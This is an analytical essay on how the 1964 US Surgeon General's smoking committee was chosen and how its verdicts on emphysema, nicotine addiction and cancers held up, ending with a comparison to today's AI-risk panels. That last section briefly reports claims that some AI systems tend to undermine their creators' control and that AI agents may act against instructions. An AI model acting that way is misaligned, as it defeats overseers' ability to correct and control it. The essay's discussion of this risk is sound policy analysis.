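The Committee's caution about emphysema is harder to defend. Chronic bronchitis and emphysema together killed 546 cigarette smokers, when about 90 deaths were expected, a ratio of 6.1. The ratio for cancer of the larynx was lower, at 5.4, and was based on only 75 deaths. Yet the Committee named cigarettes as a cause of cancer of the larynx and of chronic bronchitis, but not of emphysema.

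The Committee had some reason to separate emphysema from chronic bronchitis, because a combined death ratio does not show how much of the excess among smokers belongs to each disease. But emphysema is a disease in which the air sacs of the lung break down, and pathologists had found a "remarkably close association" between smoking and ruptured walls in the air sacs. The Committee said that nobody could yet relate these changes to emphysema with certainty. This seems too demanding, especially since the Committee also noted that non-smokers seldom died of the disease. Only three years later, the Surgeon General put emphysema among the diseases caused mainly by smoking, although the 1969 report made the weaker claim that smoking "can contribute" to it.

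The Committee's caution was probably right in the case of cirrhosis of the liver. Smokers died of cirrhosis at 2.2 times the expected rate, a stronger association than the one with coronary disease. But several studies had found that heavy smokers also tended to drink heavily, and alcohol was already known to damage the liver. The Committee thought that drinking and poor nutrition might explain the deaths, and it left the question open. The CDC did not include cirrhosis among the diseases it attributed to smoking in 2004. If the Committee had blamed cigarettes for every disease that killed smokers at more than 1.5 times the expected rate, it would have been right about heart disease but probably wrong about cirrhosis.

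The Committee had evidence beyond the retrospective studies on lung cancer in women. Pathologists had found that women who smoked generally had the same changes in the lining of their airways as men who smoked, although with fewer abnormal cells at the same level of smoking. Nobody had suggested why smoke would cause lung cancer in men but not in women. The Committee could reasonably have said that smoking probably caused lung cancer in women and that the size of the risk was uncertain.

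### Habit or addiction?

The Committee made a different kind of mistake about nicotine. It stated that smokers had a habit rather than an addiction, instead of leaving the question open. It relied on definitions that a World Health Organization expert committee had published in 1957.

| | Addiction | Habituation |
|---|---|---|
| Desire for the drug | Overpowering; the user will obtain it by any means | A desire, but not a compulsion |
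| Dose | Tends to increase | Little or no tendency to increase |
| Dependence | Psychological and generally physical | Some psychological, no physical |
| Harm | To the individual and to society | If any, mainly to the individual |

Addiction also had to involve periodic or chronic intoxication. These definitions suited morphine and alcohol, and the Committee had a reasonable case under them. Cigarettes do not intoxicate smokers, and nicotine makes them ill if they keep raising the dose. Many heavy smokers had stopped abruptly without significant symptoms. Others became restless, anxious or sleepless, but researchers disagreed about whether this lasted for days, weeks or months. The Committee concluded that there was no characteristic withdrawal syndrome and therefore no physical dependence.

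Much of the evidence in the same chapter pointed toward addiction. Tobacco without nicotine did not satisfy smokers. In an uncontrolled experiment, a researcher named Johnston gave smokers nicotine by injection or by mouth, and their urge to smoke fell greatly. The Committee accepted that smoking became compulsive in some heavy smokers and that users acquired some tolerance. But it treated the absence of physical dependence as almost decisive, although the World Health Organization had written only that addiction "generally" involved such dependence.

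The chapter also relied on an assumption about what addicts were like. According to the chapter, psychiatrists generally thought that addiction arose from serious personality defects, and few people would believe that everyone who used tobacco, coffee or tea needed mental care. This argument concerns the reputation of smokers and has little bearing on what nicotine does to them.

Seevers, the Committee's pharmacologist, handled this subject. According to the Cancer History Project, he followed the World Health Organization's definitions. *Nicotine addiction, Maurice Seevers, and the first surgeon general report* (2021), which draws on cigarette industry documents, attributes the verdict primarily to him and reports that it prevailed over other members' objections. It also finds that he had consulted for the industry and had long argued that nicotine use was a habituation, and concludes that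 the selection rules should have excluded him.

The public-position rule concerned smoking and health, so it is debatable whether it covered a view on nicotine. But Seevers clearly already had a position on the question he was judging. The chapter cites his own publications for two central claims, that psychological dependence is common to all drug habits and that tobacco does not meet the tests for physical dependence. Schuman had been able to rewrite Burdette's chapter, but no other member knew as much about drugs as Seevers did.

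His industry work does not prove he argued in bad faith. The definitions were official, and the National Library of Medicine attributes the verdict partly to limited knowledge of nicotine and partly to disagreement about what addiction meant. But *Nicotine addiction, Maurice Seevers, and the first surgeon general report* found multiple sources from the time that supported calling smoking an addiction, so the Committee could have reported that experts disagreed.

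In a 1988 report, the Surgeon General reversed the verdict, concluding that tobacco is addictive, that nicotine is the drug responsible, and that the processes involved resemble those in addiction to heroin and cocaine. Researchers had learned more about nicotine by then, but ideas of addiction had also changed, and intoxication no longer seemed essential. The U.S. Surgeon General's *Smoking Cessation* (2020) calls nicotine "highly addictive".

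*If the data contradict the theory, throw out the data*, a commentary on the Surgeon General's 2010 report, challenges the claim that nicotine causes the addiction. *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction* (Elias, Hendlin and Ling, 2018) says most specialists now think that social and environmental cues, such as the sight of an ashtray or the company of friends who smoke, matter at least as much as the drug's chemical effects. The Committee stressed psychological and social influences in 1964, so its description of why people smoke has held up better than its label for smoking, "habituation".

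The label had practical consequences. Elias and colleagues quote an internal memo in which the Tobacco Institute worried that companies could not defend smoking as a "free choice" if the smoker was addicted. In 1994 Philip Morris was still arguing that cigarettes were not addictive because they did not intoxicate, and intoxication was one of the tests the Committee had used. The company did not publicly agree that nicotine was addictive until 2000.

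### Which criteria decided the verdicts?

Parascandola and colleagues tried to work out which of the five criteria mattered in practice. They compared the Committee's verdicts on four cancers with those in the Surgeon General's 1982 report, which used the same criteria. They pooled the retrospective studies each report cited, leaving out studies of women alone and those without usable numbers. This gave each cancer an odds ratio, which estimates the relative risk. They did not adjust the figures for age or other differences. Lung and laryngeal cancer were already settled, so the comparison covers six judgments.

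| Cancer and report | Pooled odds ratio | Mortality ratio in prospective studies | Supporting studies of human tissue | Judged causal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung, 1964 | 5.4 | 10.8 | Yes | Yes |
| Larynx, 1964 | 4.5 | 5.4 | Yes | Yes |
| Oesophagus, 1964 | 2.4 | 3.4 | None cited | No |
| Bladder, 1964 | 2.3 | 1.9 | None cited | No |
| Oesophagus, 1982 | 3.1 | 1.8 to 6.4 | Yes | Yes |
| Bladder, 1982 | 2.0 | 1.4 to 2.9 | None cited | No |

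This comparison is the basis for their view that strength and coherence mattered most. Neither panel called an association causal if the pooled odds ratio was below 3. Consistency seemed to matter less. In 1982, 16 of 18 studies linked smoking to bladder cancer, but the panel left open whether smoking was the cause. In 1964, 14 of 17 studies had been enough for the Committee to call smoking a cause of cancer of the larynx. Of the four cancers, the Committee mentioned specificity and the temporal relationship only for lung cancer.

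Six judgments are too few to show which consideration was decisive. The three causal verdicts had the highest odds ratios, but they also had the tissue studies and the clearest increases in risk with dose, so any of these could have been decisive. No one had adopted an odds ratio of 3 as a threshold, since the panels never saw the pooled figures. A high ratio was not always enough for a causal verdict, as with emphysema, and coronary disease later received one despite a low ratio.

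The comparison also makes the change of judgment on oesophageal cancer look later than it was, because the Surgeon General had already called smoking a causal factor in 1979. The laboratory and tissue studies cited in 1982 may therefore have done more to confirm that judgment than to bring it about.

The 1982 Surgeon General's report did not say outright whether smoking causes bladder cancer. Its foreword called smoking a "contributory factor", a term that "by no means excludes the possibility of a causal role", and gave estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of bladder cancers were related to smoking. In 1990 the Surgeon General called smoking a cause of bladder cancer and reported that quitting cut the risk by about half within a few years.

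### No false accusations, many open questions

None of the Committee's four causal verdicts has proved wrong. The CDC wrote in 2004 that there had "never been any reason to reverse earlier conclusions of causality". The CDC was a government agency assessing its own predecessors, and its review did not cover pipes, but nothing in the later evidence contradicts it. Four verdicts are still a short record, since a panel that was wrong one time in five would get all four right about 41 per cent of the time.

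The list of effects it left open is much longer. By 2004 the Surgeon General had found smoking to be a cause of at least twelve conditions for which the Committee had reported an association or incomplete data, or had found no established link:

- lung cancer in women, and cancers of the oesophagus, bladder, stomach and parts of the mouth other than the lip
- coronary heart disease, stroke and aortic aneurysm
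- emphysema and pneumonia
- peptic ulcer and low birth weight

Most of these decisions were reasonable at the time. The data on stomach cancer were contradictory in 1964. The later conclusion that smoking causes ulcers applies only to people infected with the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori*, whose role doctors did not yet know. But the evidence already justified a stronger statement on emphysema, lung cancer in women and coronary disease. Coronary disease accounted for so many of the excess deaths among smokers that doubt about whether smoking caused it made it hard to say how many people cigarettes killed, and the Committee declined to estimate the total.

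The harm from such caution depends on how people interpret "not established". A smoker could easily read it as "probably safe", and the tobacco companies had a strong incentive to encourage that reading. Coronary disease was the only case in which the Committee told readers to assume that smoking was a cause while they waited for proof. It gave no such advice about emphysema, although emphysema's association with smoking was much stronger.

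## Did the way the Committee was set up make its verdict harder to dismiss?

The selection rules probably made it harder to accuse the ten members of bias. There is much less evidence that the rules persuaded anyone that cigarettes caused lung cancer. Earlier reviewers had reached nearly the same verdict without letting outside groups veto members or excluding people who had taken a public position on smoking. But the 1964 report also had more data, more publicity and a government sponsor, so its reception doesn't show how much the rules mattered.

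### A Saturday in January

Terry released the report on 11 January 1964, in the State Department auditorium where Prina had questioned Kennedy. According to the National Library of Medicine, he chose a Saturday because the stock market was closed and the Sunday papers could carry the story. Newsweek's *Cigarette Smoking Is a Health Hazard* (1964) put the number of reporters at 125, though other accounts put it at about 200. They could not leave to file a story, and had 90 minutes to read the 387 pages before Terry and his colleagues took questions.

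Terry presented the Committee's overall judgment, that cigarette smoking was a serious enough hazard to "warrant appropriate remedial action". LeMaistre and colleagues write that in December the members had spent about 20 minutes rejecting one another's endings for that sentence, and accepted LeMaistre's because they were too tired to go on. Newsweek thought the call for remedial action was the real news and called the rest of the verdict "not surprising", since Denmark, Britain and many American medical groups had already blamed cigarettes.

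Reporters also asked whether the members had changed their own smoking habits. Fieser said he still smoked Larks, a brand with a charcoal filter. Schuman said he had changed nothing, so that nobody could accuse him of prejudging the result.

CBS and NBC broadcast special programmes the same day. The Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *Blowing Smoke* lists fourteen related articles in the next morning's *New York Times*, including sketches of the members. According to Mother Jones' *1964 The scientist and the lawyer* (1996), the newspaper called the findings "a severe blow" to the industry because they dismissed its objections one by one. Life's *Verdict on Cigarets* (1964) gave a different reason for taking the report seriously. It told readers that all this had been said before, but now it came with "greater authority" from distinguished medical men "whose appointments were approved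 by the tobacco industry". This is good evidence that at least one widely read magazine thought the industry's veto mattered.

### What the industry said in public and in private

George Allen of the Tobacco Institute replied within hours that the report was "not the final chapter" and that more research was needed, as The Press' *Tobacco Industry Says More To Be Known* (1964) reported. Howard Cullman, a director of Philip Morris, told Newsweek that the industry did not accept that tobacco contained any harmful agents. Clarence Cook Little said scientists did not yet know enough to judge any suspected cause. The governor of North Carolina, a tobacco state, called the report "an inconclusive rehash of old information", and Joseph Berkson told Life he still thought it "very doubtful" that smoking caused lung cancer.

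These statements show that LeMaistre and colleagues exaggerate when they describe the industry as almost silent for several weeks, but they are right that it did not try to refute the report in detail.

All of these critics attacked the evidence or asked for more of it, and none called the members unfair. LeMaistre and Farber had good reason to remember any attack on themselves, but their book's account of the aftermath describes attacks on the science and pressure on the Surgeon General's office. Allen had helped agree on the Committee's rules, so it would have been hard for him to call it biased.

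But the industry had also focused on the evidence when it had no part in choosing the reviewers. LeMaistre and colleagues say that it hired Hill and Knowlton to help attack the validity of the Royal College's report in 1962. Perhaps it simply preferred to argue about science, though it did sometimes attack people. The CDC recounts that when Surgeon General C. Everett Koop reported on the dangers of secondhand smoke in 1986, the industry called his report political and questioned his motives. Koop was already campaigning against smoking, so he was a much easier target than ten scientists who had taken no public position on it.

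The companies' private papers suggest other reasons for their restraint. In July 1963 Addison Yeaman, the chief lawyer at Brown and Williamson, assumed that the Committee, which the industry had approved, would blame cigarettes for lung cancer. LeMaistre and colleagues quote his memo, in which he wrote that the industry must either disprove the charge or find the harmful substances and remove them. He thought the odds were "greatly against" proving that smoke contained no cause of disease, so he expected the industry to lose on the evidence.

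George Weissman, the president of Philip Morris's tobacco company, wrote to his chairman on 29 January 1964 that the "propaganda blast" had been tremendous but the public had reacted more mildly than he had feared. He wanted to give smokers a "psychological crutch" to keep smoking, and suggested that somebody approach cartoonists and television gag writers, though not in the industry's name, according to SourceWatch's *Countering the 1964 U.S. Surgeon General's Report on Smoking*. A company with that plan had little to gain from keeping the report in the news. Lawyers may also have limited the industry's publicity. A later commentary in the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *Smoking and health a potpourri of industry thought* (2025) says that "the heavy hand of the legal departments" and indecision had held back many publicity ideas.

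The veto may therefore have protected the members from one kind of attack. The companies' muted response doesn't prove that it did, because they had reasons to keep quiet whoever had written the report.

### The doctors' association and the doctors

The American Medical Association had also helped set the selection rules, but it did not endorse the result. A few weeks before the report's release, it had voted to begin its own long-term research on smoking, which pleased the tobacco companies because it implied that the existing evidence was not enough. On 11 January the Association's president, Edward Annis, spoke of "strong evidence" linking smoking to cancer, but said that the new research would look for whatever in smoke might cause disease and try to eliminate it.

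The association's position over the rest of the year was confusing. According to Blizzard's *U.S. Smoking Habits Have Come a Long Way, Baby*, it officially defined smoking as a serious health hazard in 1964. Yet that year it also published a brochure that listed "suspected" hazards and portrayed the experts as divided, and its officials opposed warning labels. It also refused to join a new council of health organisations that the PHS had helped create.

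LeMaistre and colleagues point out that the American Medical Association received millions of dollars in research money from the tobacco industry. The CDC adds that the association needed the votes of tobacco-state congressmen against Medicare, the proposed government health insurance. Either reason would explain why the association could help select ten members it considered fair and still not commit itself to their verdict.

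Individual doctors were easier to convince. In a 1960 poll, 33 per cent of physicians said smoking was definitely linked to lung cancer and another 31 per cent said it probably was. In a 1965 PHS survey of more than 5,000 physicians, over 90 per cent associated the two, though "associated" is a weaker word, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Doctors had also been turning against smoking for years, and the share who smoked had fallen from 60 per cent in 1949 to 30 per cent by 1964. But 36 per cent of Oregon physicians surveyed in 1965 said they had changed their use of tobacco in response to the report, which is unusually direct evidence of its influence.

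### What the public believed

Gallup had been asking Americans since 1954 whether they thought smoking was one of the causes of lung cancer. *North American Public Opinion on Health and Smoking* (Duch, Tedin and Williams, 2018) collects the results.

| Survey | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| June 1954 | 39% | 28% |
| June–July 1957 | 50% | 24% |
| July 1958 | 44% | 30% |
| June 1959 | 55% | 22% |
| June 1961 | 50% | 27% |
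| June 1962 | 47% | 24% |
| July 1963 | 53% | 22% |
| March 1964 | 62% | 17% |
| July 1969 | 67% | 12% |

LeMaistre and colleagues give 38 per cent for 1962, well below the 47 per cent here, but a series that repeats one question is more reliable.

Belief rose by nine points between July 1963 and March 1964. Each survey had about 1,600 people, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the rise. Still, belief had risen by eleven points between 1958 and 1959 and then slipped back, so a single jump is not very convincing. The 1964 rise is more convincing because it lasted. In a 1966 Harris poll, 40 per cent called smoking a major cause of lung cancer and 27 per cent a minor one, for a total of 67 per cent, the same figure Gallup found three years later.

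In a 1966 PHS survey, more than 60 per cent of smokers still agreed that the link with cancer was "not yet proved" because it was "only based on statistics", an objection the Committee had spent much of its report answering. Well over half of smokers also thought that most people would not be convinced until the tobacco industry itself admitted the harm. If people were waiting for that admission, the industry's approval of the Committee's members was a poor substitute, because the companies could still reject the Committee's conclusion.

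### A brief fall in sales

Smokers did react at first. Manufacturers shipped 29.2 billion cigarettes in February 1964, 8.8 billion (about 23 per cent) fewer than in February 1963, according to U.S. News & World Report's *Smoking Scare?* (1965). TIME's *Tobacco Symptoms of Slump* reported that several companies put their factories on three- or four-day weeks. Shipments of pipe and other smoking tobacco rose from 5.0 million to nearly 8.2 million pounds, and cigar sales jumped too. Many smokers had evidently understood that the Committee thought pipes and cigars much less dangerous, and believed it enough to try them.

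By the end of March, cigarette shipments were only about 4 per cent below the previous year's. For 1964 as a whole, the Department of Agriculture estimated a fall of 3 per cent, while the foreword to LeMaistre and colleagues' book puts it at 5 per cent.

Cigarette sales had also dropped sharply in Britain after the Royal College reported in March 1962, but by the end of 1963 they had reached a record. The College had not let the industry veto members or excluded people who had taken a public position on smoking, yet its report frightened smokers in much the same way and for about as long. Sales are a poor measure of belief, though, because a smoker may accept that cigarettes cause cancer and be unable to stop.

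### Five other explanations

The CDC says the way the Committee produced its report "gave it a status and authority beyond the previous reviews". It means the whole procedure, including the secrecy, the systematic review and the explicit criteria, as well as the choice of members. LeMaistre and colleagues give six reasons why the industry did not challenge the report as it had earlier ones: the breadth of the review, the criteria for causation, the detailed display of evidence, the tissue studies, the population studies, and the time and number of people involved. They do not mention the veto. The former Committee members among them might prefer to credit their work over the rules that got them appointed, but they also knew that work best.

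Comparing the report with two earlier verdicts shows how many things changed at once.

| | Burney, 1959 | Royal College, 1962 | Committee, 1964 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government sponsor | Yes | No | Yes |
| Industry veto | No | No | Yes |
| Public-position rule | No | No | Yes |
| Form | Journal article | Report by a medical college | 387-page report |
| Industry's first response | Strong criticism | Organised public attack | Short calls for more research |

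Burney had also spoken as Surgeon General, so government sponsorship alone cannot explain the difference. His statements were the opinions of officials, and one journal editor had been able to undercut them. In 1964 the government published the judgment of ten outsiders, which was harder for a single editor to answer. Newsweek nevertheless treated the report as the United States finally putting its full authority behind the case against cigarettes, although Terry had told reporters it was not yet the PHS's official position.

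The Committee also had more data than its predecessors, which made its verdict sounder. Better data can explain why informed doctors changed their minds, but is less likely to explain why the public did, since few people would have known that the number of prospective studies had grown.

The report's thoroughness probably mattered more. The *New York Times* was impressed that the Committee had dealt with the objections one by one, which Burney could not have done in a journal article. Few readers would work through all 387 pages, but journalists and doctors could look up a particular objection and find an answer.

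Publicity is another strong possible explanation for the report's influence. Burney's statements had gone to medical journals, state health officers and the American Medical Association, and the public paid them little attention. Terry presented the Committee's report in front of television cameras after more than a year of suspense. But most Americans had already heard the claim. In June 1954, 90 per cent told Gallup that they had heard or read that smoking might cause lung cancer, and in 1957, 77 per cent had heard of an American Cancer Society report, a figure George Gallup called phenomenal. Only about half the public believed the claim, so hearing it again was unlikely to be enough to persuade the rest. The publicity of 1964 may have worked because people heard the claim from a source they trusted more.

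The timing of the report also made its verdict harder to dismiss. Belief in the link between smoking and lung cancer had risen from 47 to 53 per cent in the year before the release, and most doctors accepted it. The Committee may have received some credit for a change that was already under way.

If Terry had published the same 387 pages, with the same press conference, under the names of Hammond, Cornfield and eight other known critics of smoking, newspapers would still have put the story on their front pages. But Allen could have replied that Terry had chosen a panel that had already decided against smoking, and Life could not have told readers that the industry had approved the panel. The report would have lost some authority, though probably not most of it, given how the British reacted to the Royal College's report.

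The veto also left the Committee open to criticism. When Congressman MacGregor complained of a conflict of interest, Terry answered that nobody had joined the Committee unless the health organisations, the government departments and the industry all agreed that he was suitable. This was a good reply because both sides had a veto, but MacGregor's complaint would have been much harder to answer if the Committee had cleared cigarettes. The industry's role in choosing the members added to the report's authority mainly because the members then found against the industry.

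### When the companies joined the work

The National Cancer Institute gave the industry a larger role in its Tobacco Working Group, which met from 1968 until the late 1970s to help develop less hazardous cigarettes. In 1966 experts convened by the Surgeon General had recommended progressively lower tar and nicotine, and the institute needed people who knew how to make such cigarettes. Scientists from the major cigarette companies therefore served in the group alongside government and university researchers.

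The companies had influenced the Committee's membership before it met, but they had no representatives on it. In the Working Group, their employees could help shape the research for years. The Working Group's goal also suited the companies better. The Committee asked whether cigarettes caused disease, and the answer could only hurt sales. A project to make cigarettes safer assumed that people would go on smoking, and it gave the companies a reason to tell worried customers that safer cigarettes were coming.

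The group also depended much more on what the companies knew. Smokers who switched to low-tar brands often inhaled more deeply or smoked more, so machine measurements of tar did not reliably show how much reached their lungs. The companies had studied how people smoked and how much nicotine they wanted, but kept much of that research to themselves. The Committee had faced the same difficulty with filters and additives, but not with its main question.

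## How do panels on AI risk choose members and handle the industry?

Three bodies now assess AI risk for governments, and none of them uses either of Terry's rules. Companies cannot strike names from the list of candidates, and people who have spoken publicly about AI can be members. The panels depend on AI companies for much of their evidence, as the Tobacco Working Group depended on the cigarette makers, but they differ greatly from one another in how they treat company staff. The International AI Safety Report sends them drafts to review, the United Nations accepts them as panel members, and the European Union keeps them off its panel.

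### Who appoints whom

Britain started the International AI Safety Report after hosting a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. It asked Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair the work. The procedures in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) give Bengio far more power than Terry had over the Committee. He appoints the writers and senior advisers, sets the scope and decides the final wording. Governments nominate only the Expert Advisory Panel, whose members comment on drafts. If they cannot agree, Bengio decides, and anyone who still disagrees can have their view noted in a footnote or an appendix. Contributors must be transparent about their interests, but no interest disqualifies them from contributing.

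Britain wrote these procedures for the first report. The UK government's web page *International AI Safety Report* (2024), updated in July 2025, still describes them and refers to the second report as forthcoming.

That second edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), appeared in February 2026 and had 24 senior advisers and more than 30 writers. Eighteen companies reviewed it, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but no writer lists any of those five as an employer. The writers used reviewers' comments where they thought it appropriate. The first advisory panel included an official from the US Department of Commerce, but the 2026 edition does not list the United States among the countries that nominated advisers.

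The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), the Secretary-General holds an open call and recommends a list, and the Assembly appoints the members for three years. More than 2,600 people applied, according to the panel's *FAQ*. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest, and members must keep their disclosures up to date. The resolution bars employees of the UN system but not employees of AI companies. It allows up to two members with the same affiliation, so one company could hold two seats.

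The 60 experts on the EU's scientific panel advise the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, and can alert it to systemic risks. The Commission appoints them after an open call. According to the European Commission's *Scientific panel of independent experts* (2025), they cannot work for an AI provider, or have a contract with one, if this could affect their independence. They must also declare their interests, including relevant circumstances of close family members. In its call for experts, the European Commission (2025) promised to publish these declarations.

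| | The Committee | International AI Safety Report | UN panel | EU scientific panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominations | Health bodies, agencies and the industry | Governments, for advisers only | Open call; states can nominate | Open call |
| Appointment | Surgeon General | Chair appoints the writers | General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | European Commission |
| Company veto over names | Yes | No | No | No |
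| Conflict rule | No public position on smoking; nothing on money | Transparency about interests | Disclosure | No compromising job or contract with an AI provider; published declarations |
| Role of company staff | Consultants and witnesses | Reviewers | Can be members | Not eligible |
| Final text and disagreement | Members; unanimous, with no minority report | Chair; advisers' dissent can go in a footnote or appendix | Panel; "broad consensus" | Advice and alerts to the AI Office |
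| Recommendations | Left to Phase II | Excluded | "Non-prescriptive" | Advising on enforcement is part of the job |

### What a reader can conclude from the names

Neither of the two international AI reports has the unanimity that the Committee required. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) stated in its preliminary report of July that no member had to endorse every point. Bengio and colleagues stated that their report does not necessarily represent the views of the chair or any individual writer or adviser. Their senior advisers included Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that AI could escape human control, and Arvind Narayanan, a prominent sceptic of such warnings, but readers cannot infer that both accept any particular sentence.

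This arrangement prevents cautious members from holding back the rest, as they did when the Committee considered emphysema. But a report without unanimity needs to show where its contributors disagree. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) complain that the UN panel was supposed to document disagreement but "smoothed" it into a broad consensus. Lack of time may be part of the reason, since the panel finished within about three months of its first meeting. It met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online.

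The panel's members seem to control their text. The UN does not review or approve their findings, and the staff who help with drafting are accountable to the panel for content. Governments have much more influence over the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, where they approve the summary for policymakers line by line.

Agreement among the AI panels is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they share members. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, and sits on the EU panel. Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir advise him on the report and sit on the UN panel. Seán Ó héigeartaigh, whom the EU panel's members chose as their chair, informally reviewed the 2026 report. The American reviews of smoking in the 1950s also shared members, which made their agreement weaker evidence too.

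### Too close to companies, or to governments?

The most obvious criticism of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI concerns its members from companies. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke writes that four of the 40 members have their main jobs at big American technology firms. Oweke, who once negotiated on AI for a bloc of developing countries, doubts that the panel can stay free of industry influence. The panel's *Panel Members* lists people from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Salesforce, along with a managing director at Russia's Sberbank and a co-founder of the Spanish company Multiverse Computing.

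Four members cannot outvote 36, and they know things about commercial AI that a professor may not. The greater problem is that outsiders cannot check members' interests. Tucker and colleagues found no published declarations for individual members, and no figures for how much the panel's donors gave. The donors are Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, which they describe as rooted in technology wealth. They stress that none of this is evidence of capture. They recommend a searchable database of members' interests, like the one the European Medicines Agency has for its experts, and a standing committee that could make members withdraw from particular decisions. One of them, Virginia Dignum, sat on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel, so their criticism is not hostility to the idea itself.

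Other critics worried about government influence. Before the Assembly appointed the members, someone requested a vote on the whole list. The Inquirer reported that the United States objected to giving authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, and to what its representative called "the nontransparent way" the panel was chosen. Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest involving the expert Russia had nominated, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

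The blogger Stephen Arnold made the opposite complaint about the International AI Safety Report in *An International AI Panel* (2024). When Britain named the first advisory panel, he noted that officials and academics dominated it and that nobody came from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI or Facebook. He also doubted that a panel could write as fast as AI spread. His post is a brief, sarcastic list, but its point about missing expertise is fair. The companies later served as reviewers, which partly addresses this concern.

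A separate project has given the industry a more formal role. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists a steering committee that includes Bengio and Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers. Meserole's position somewhat resembles that of George Allen of the Tobacco Institute in July 1962, except that Allen helped set the rules for the Surgeon General's Committee but did not join it.

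The EU's ban on company ties is the strictest of these rules. It covers an expert's own job and contracts, but does not make clear how to treat an expert whose employer has an agreement with a provider. The 2026 report lists Charlotte Stix, a member of the EU panel, as a researcher at Apollo Research, a safety laboratory. In November 2026, OpenAI named Apollo as one of four outside organisations that would assess its work from inside the company. Excluding all experts in this position would make the panel look more independent, but it would remove some of the few outsiders who have examined the most advanced models closely.

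### Who would survive the public-position rule?

Terry's rule would exclude Bengio because he has taken public positions on AI risk. On 23 September 2026 he told the UN Security Council that the dangers of AI agents acting against instructions were "real and imminent". *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* also called for governments to license frontier AI, for compulsory liability insurance, and for companies to prove to the public that their products will not be dangerous.

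The rule would exclude several of his senior advisers as well. Hinton, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang signed a statement with him that some AI systems already show an ability and a tendency to undermine their creators' efforts to control them. The statement is on the International Dialogues on AI Safety page *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world*. The rule would also exclude Atoosa Kasirzadeh, one of the report's writers, who signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Sceptics would be excluded too, including Narayanan and another of the writers, Sayash Kapoor, who argued in a 2025 essay that AI is a "normal technology" and that predictions of superintelligence are a poor basis for policy.

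The two lead writers, Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl, would be borderline cases. They and Bengio said in the title of an article that AI is advancing "far faster than our annual report can track". This claim is about speed rather than danger, but Terry's staff might still have worried about it, since Kraybill had to give up his post on the Committee for a fairly mild remark.

How many people would remain depends on how broadly the rule applies. The Committee judged the effects of one product on health, whereas the 2026 report covers eight kinds of risk, from cyberattacks and biological weapons to job losses. A single rule for all of AI would exclude an economist from judging biological weapons because she had written about unemployment. If the rule applied to each topic separately, Hinton could not judge the loss of human control over AI but could still help with the chapter on jobs. Most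 of the 24 senior advisers might then be eligible to work on at least one topic, though few specialists could judge the topic they knew best.

### Is the rule worth having?

The best argument for the rule is that a chair's opinions can influence a report's scope and wording as well as its verdict. Terry and the organisations he consulted fixed the Committee's question before any members were appointed, whereas Bengio has authority over the scope and wording of his report. The 2026 edition concentrates on risks at the frontier of AI and leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the previous edition covered. Bengio and colleagues explain that they narrowed the scope after extensive consultation, partly to avoid duplicating the UN panel's work. But a reader who thinks Bengio worries too much about catastrophe may suspect that his opinions were another reason, and the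 Security Council speech makes that suspicion harder to dispel.

Tucker and colleagues raise a similar doubt about the UN panel, asking why it gave so much attention to frontier AI and catastrophic risk, and less to harms that existing systems already cause. They observe that these priorities match the research interests of some of its most prominent members. They do not question those members' integrity but think the panel should have explained how it chose its topics.

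Bengio tries to keep his roles as researcher and chair apart. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, an interview about the report, he made some comments on international agreements only as a researcher. This distinction is reasonable but hard for the public to follow. Terry had also declared an opinion, but he left the judging to the committee's ten members.

The argument against the rule is that AI moves too fast for newcomers to learn the field in time. The Committee released its report 14 months after its first meeting. The UN panel cites a study finding that the length of certain software tasks AI systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that pace, the tasks they can complete would be 4 to 11 times as long at the end of a 14-month inquiry as at the start. Bengio's team has already found an annual report too slow and published two shorter updates between the first and second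 editions, including one on safeguards and risk management by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report 2025*.

A person's public position on AI is also a poor guide to whether they have a stake in the industry. The signatories of the Center for AI Safety's statement on AI risk include Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, and Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran the AI company Inflection. Tobacco executives, by contrast, did not sign warnings about lung cancer. Barring everyone who had expressed alarm about AI would therefore exclude both independent researchers and people who were building the technology, while an employee who held valuable shares and had said nothing publicly could stay.

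The rule would probably do more harm than good in a regular survey of many risks. It makes more sense for a single question on which governments need a verdict that neither side can dismiss, such as whether a certain kind of model substantially helps novices make a biological weapon. A small group with no declared view could judge that, with Hinton, Narayanan and company scientists as witnesses. The group would still need members who understood the tests well enough to notice a bad one, as Cochran did with the smoking surveys.

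### What would a company veto buy?

Like the tobacco companies, AI companies that had approved a panel's members would find it awkward to call the panel biased. But a powerful party that does not feel bound by the selection procedure can still attack the choice of members, as the United States did with the UN panel. The United States also objected to any international authority over AI, so a veto over proposed members might not have satisfied it.

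AI companies could also offer data in return for a say in who sits on the panel. The Committee could judge lung cancer without the industry's data, but much of AI risk has no equivalent of the population studies. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) reported after a meeting of experts that insisting on peer-reviewed research rules out the most current information, because the leading companies hold it privately. Neither the International AI Safety Report nor the UN panel has the power to demand this information. A government might reasonably let each company strike one or two candidates if it opened its records to the panel.

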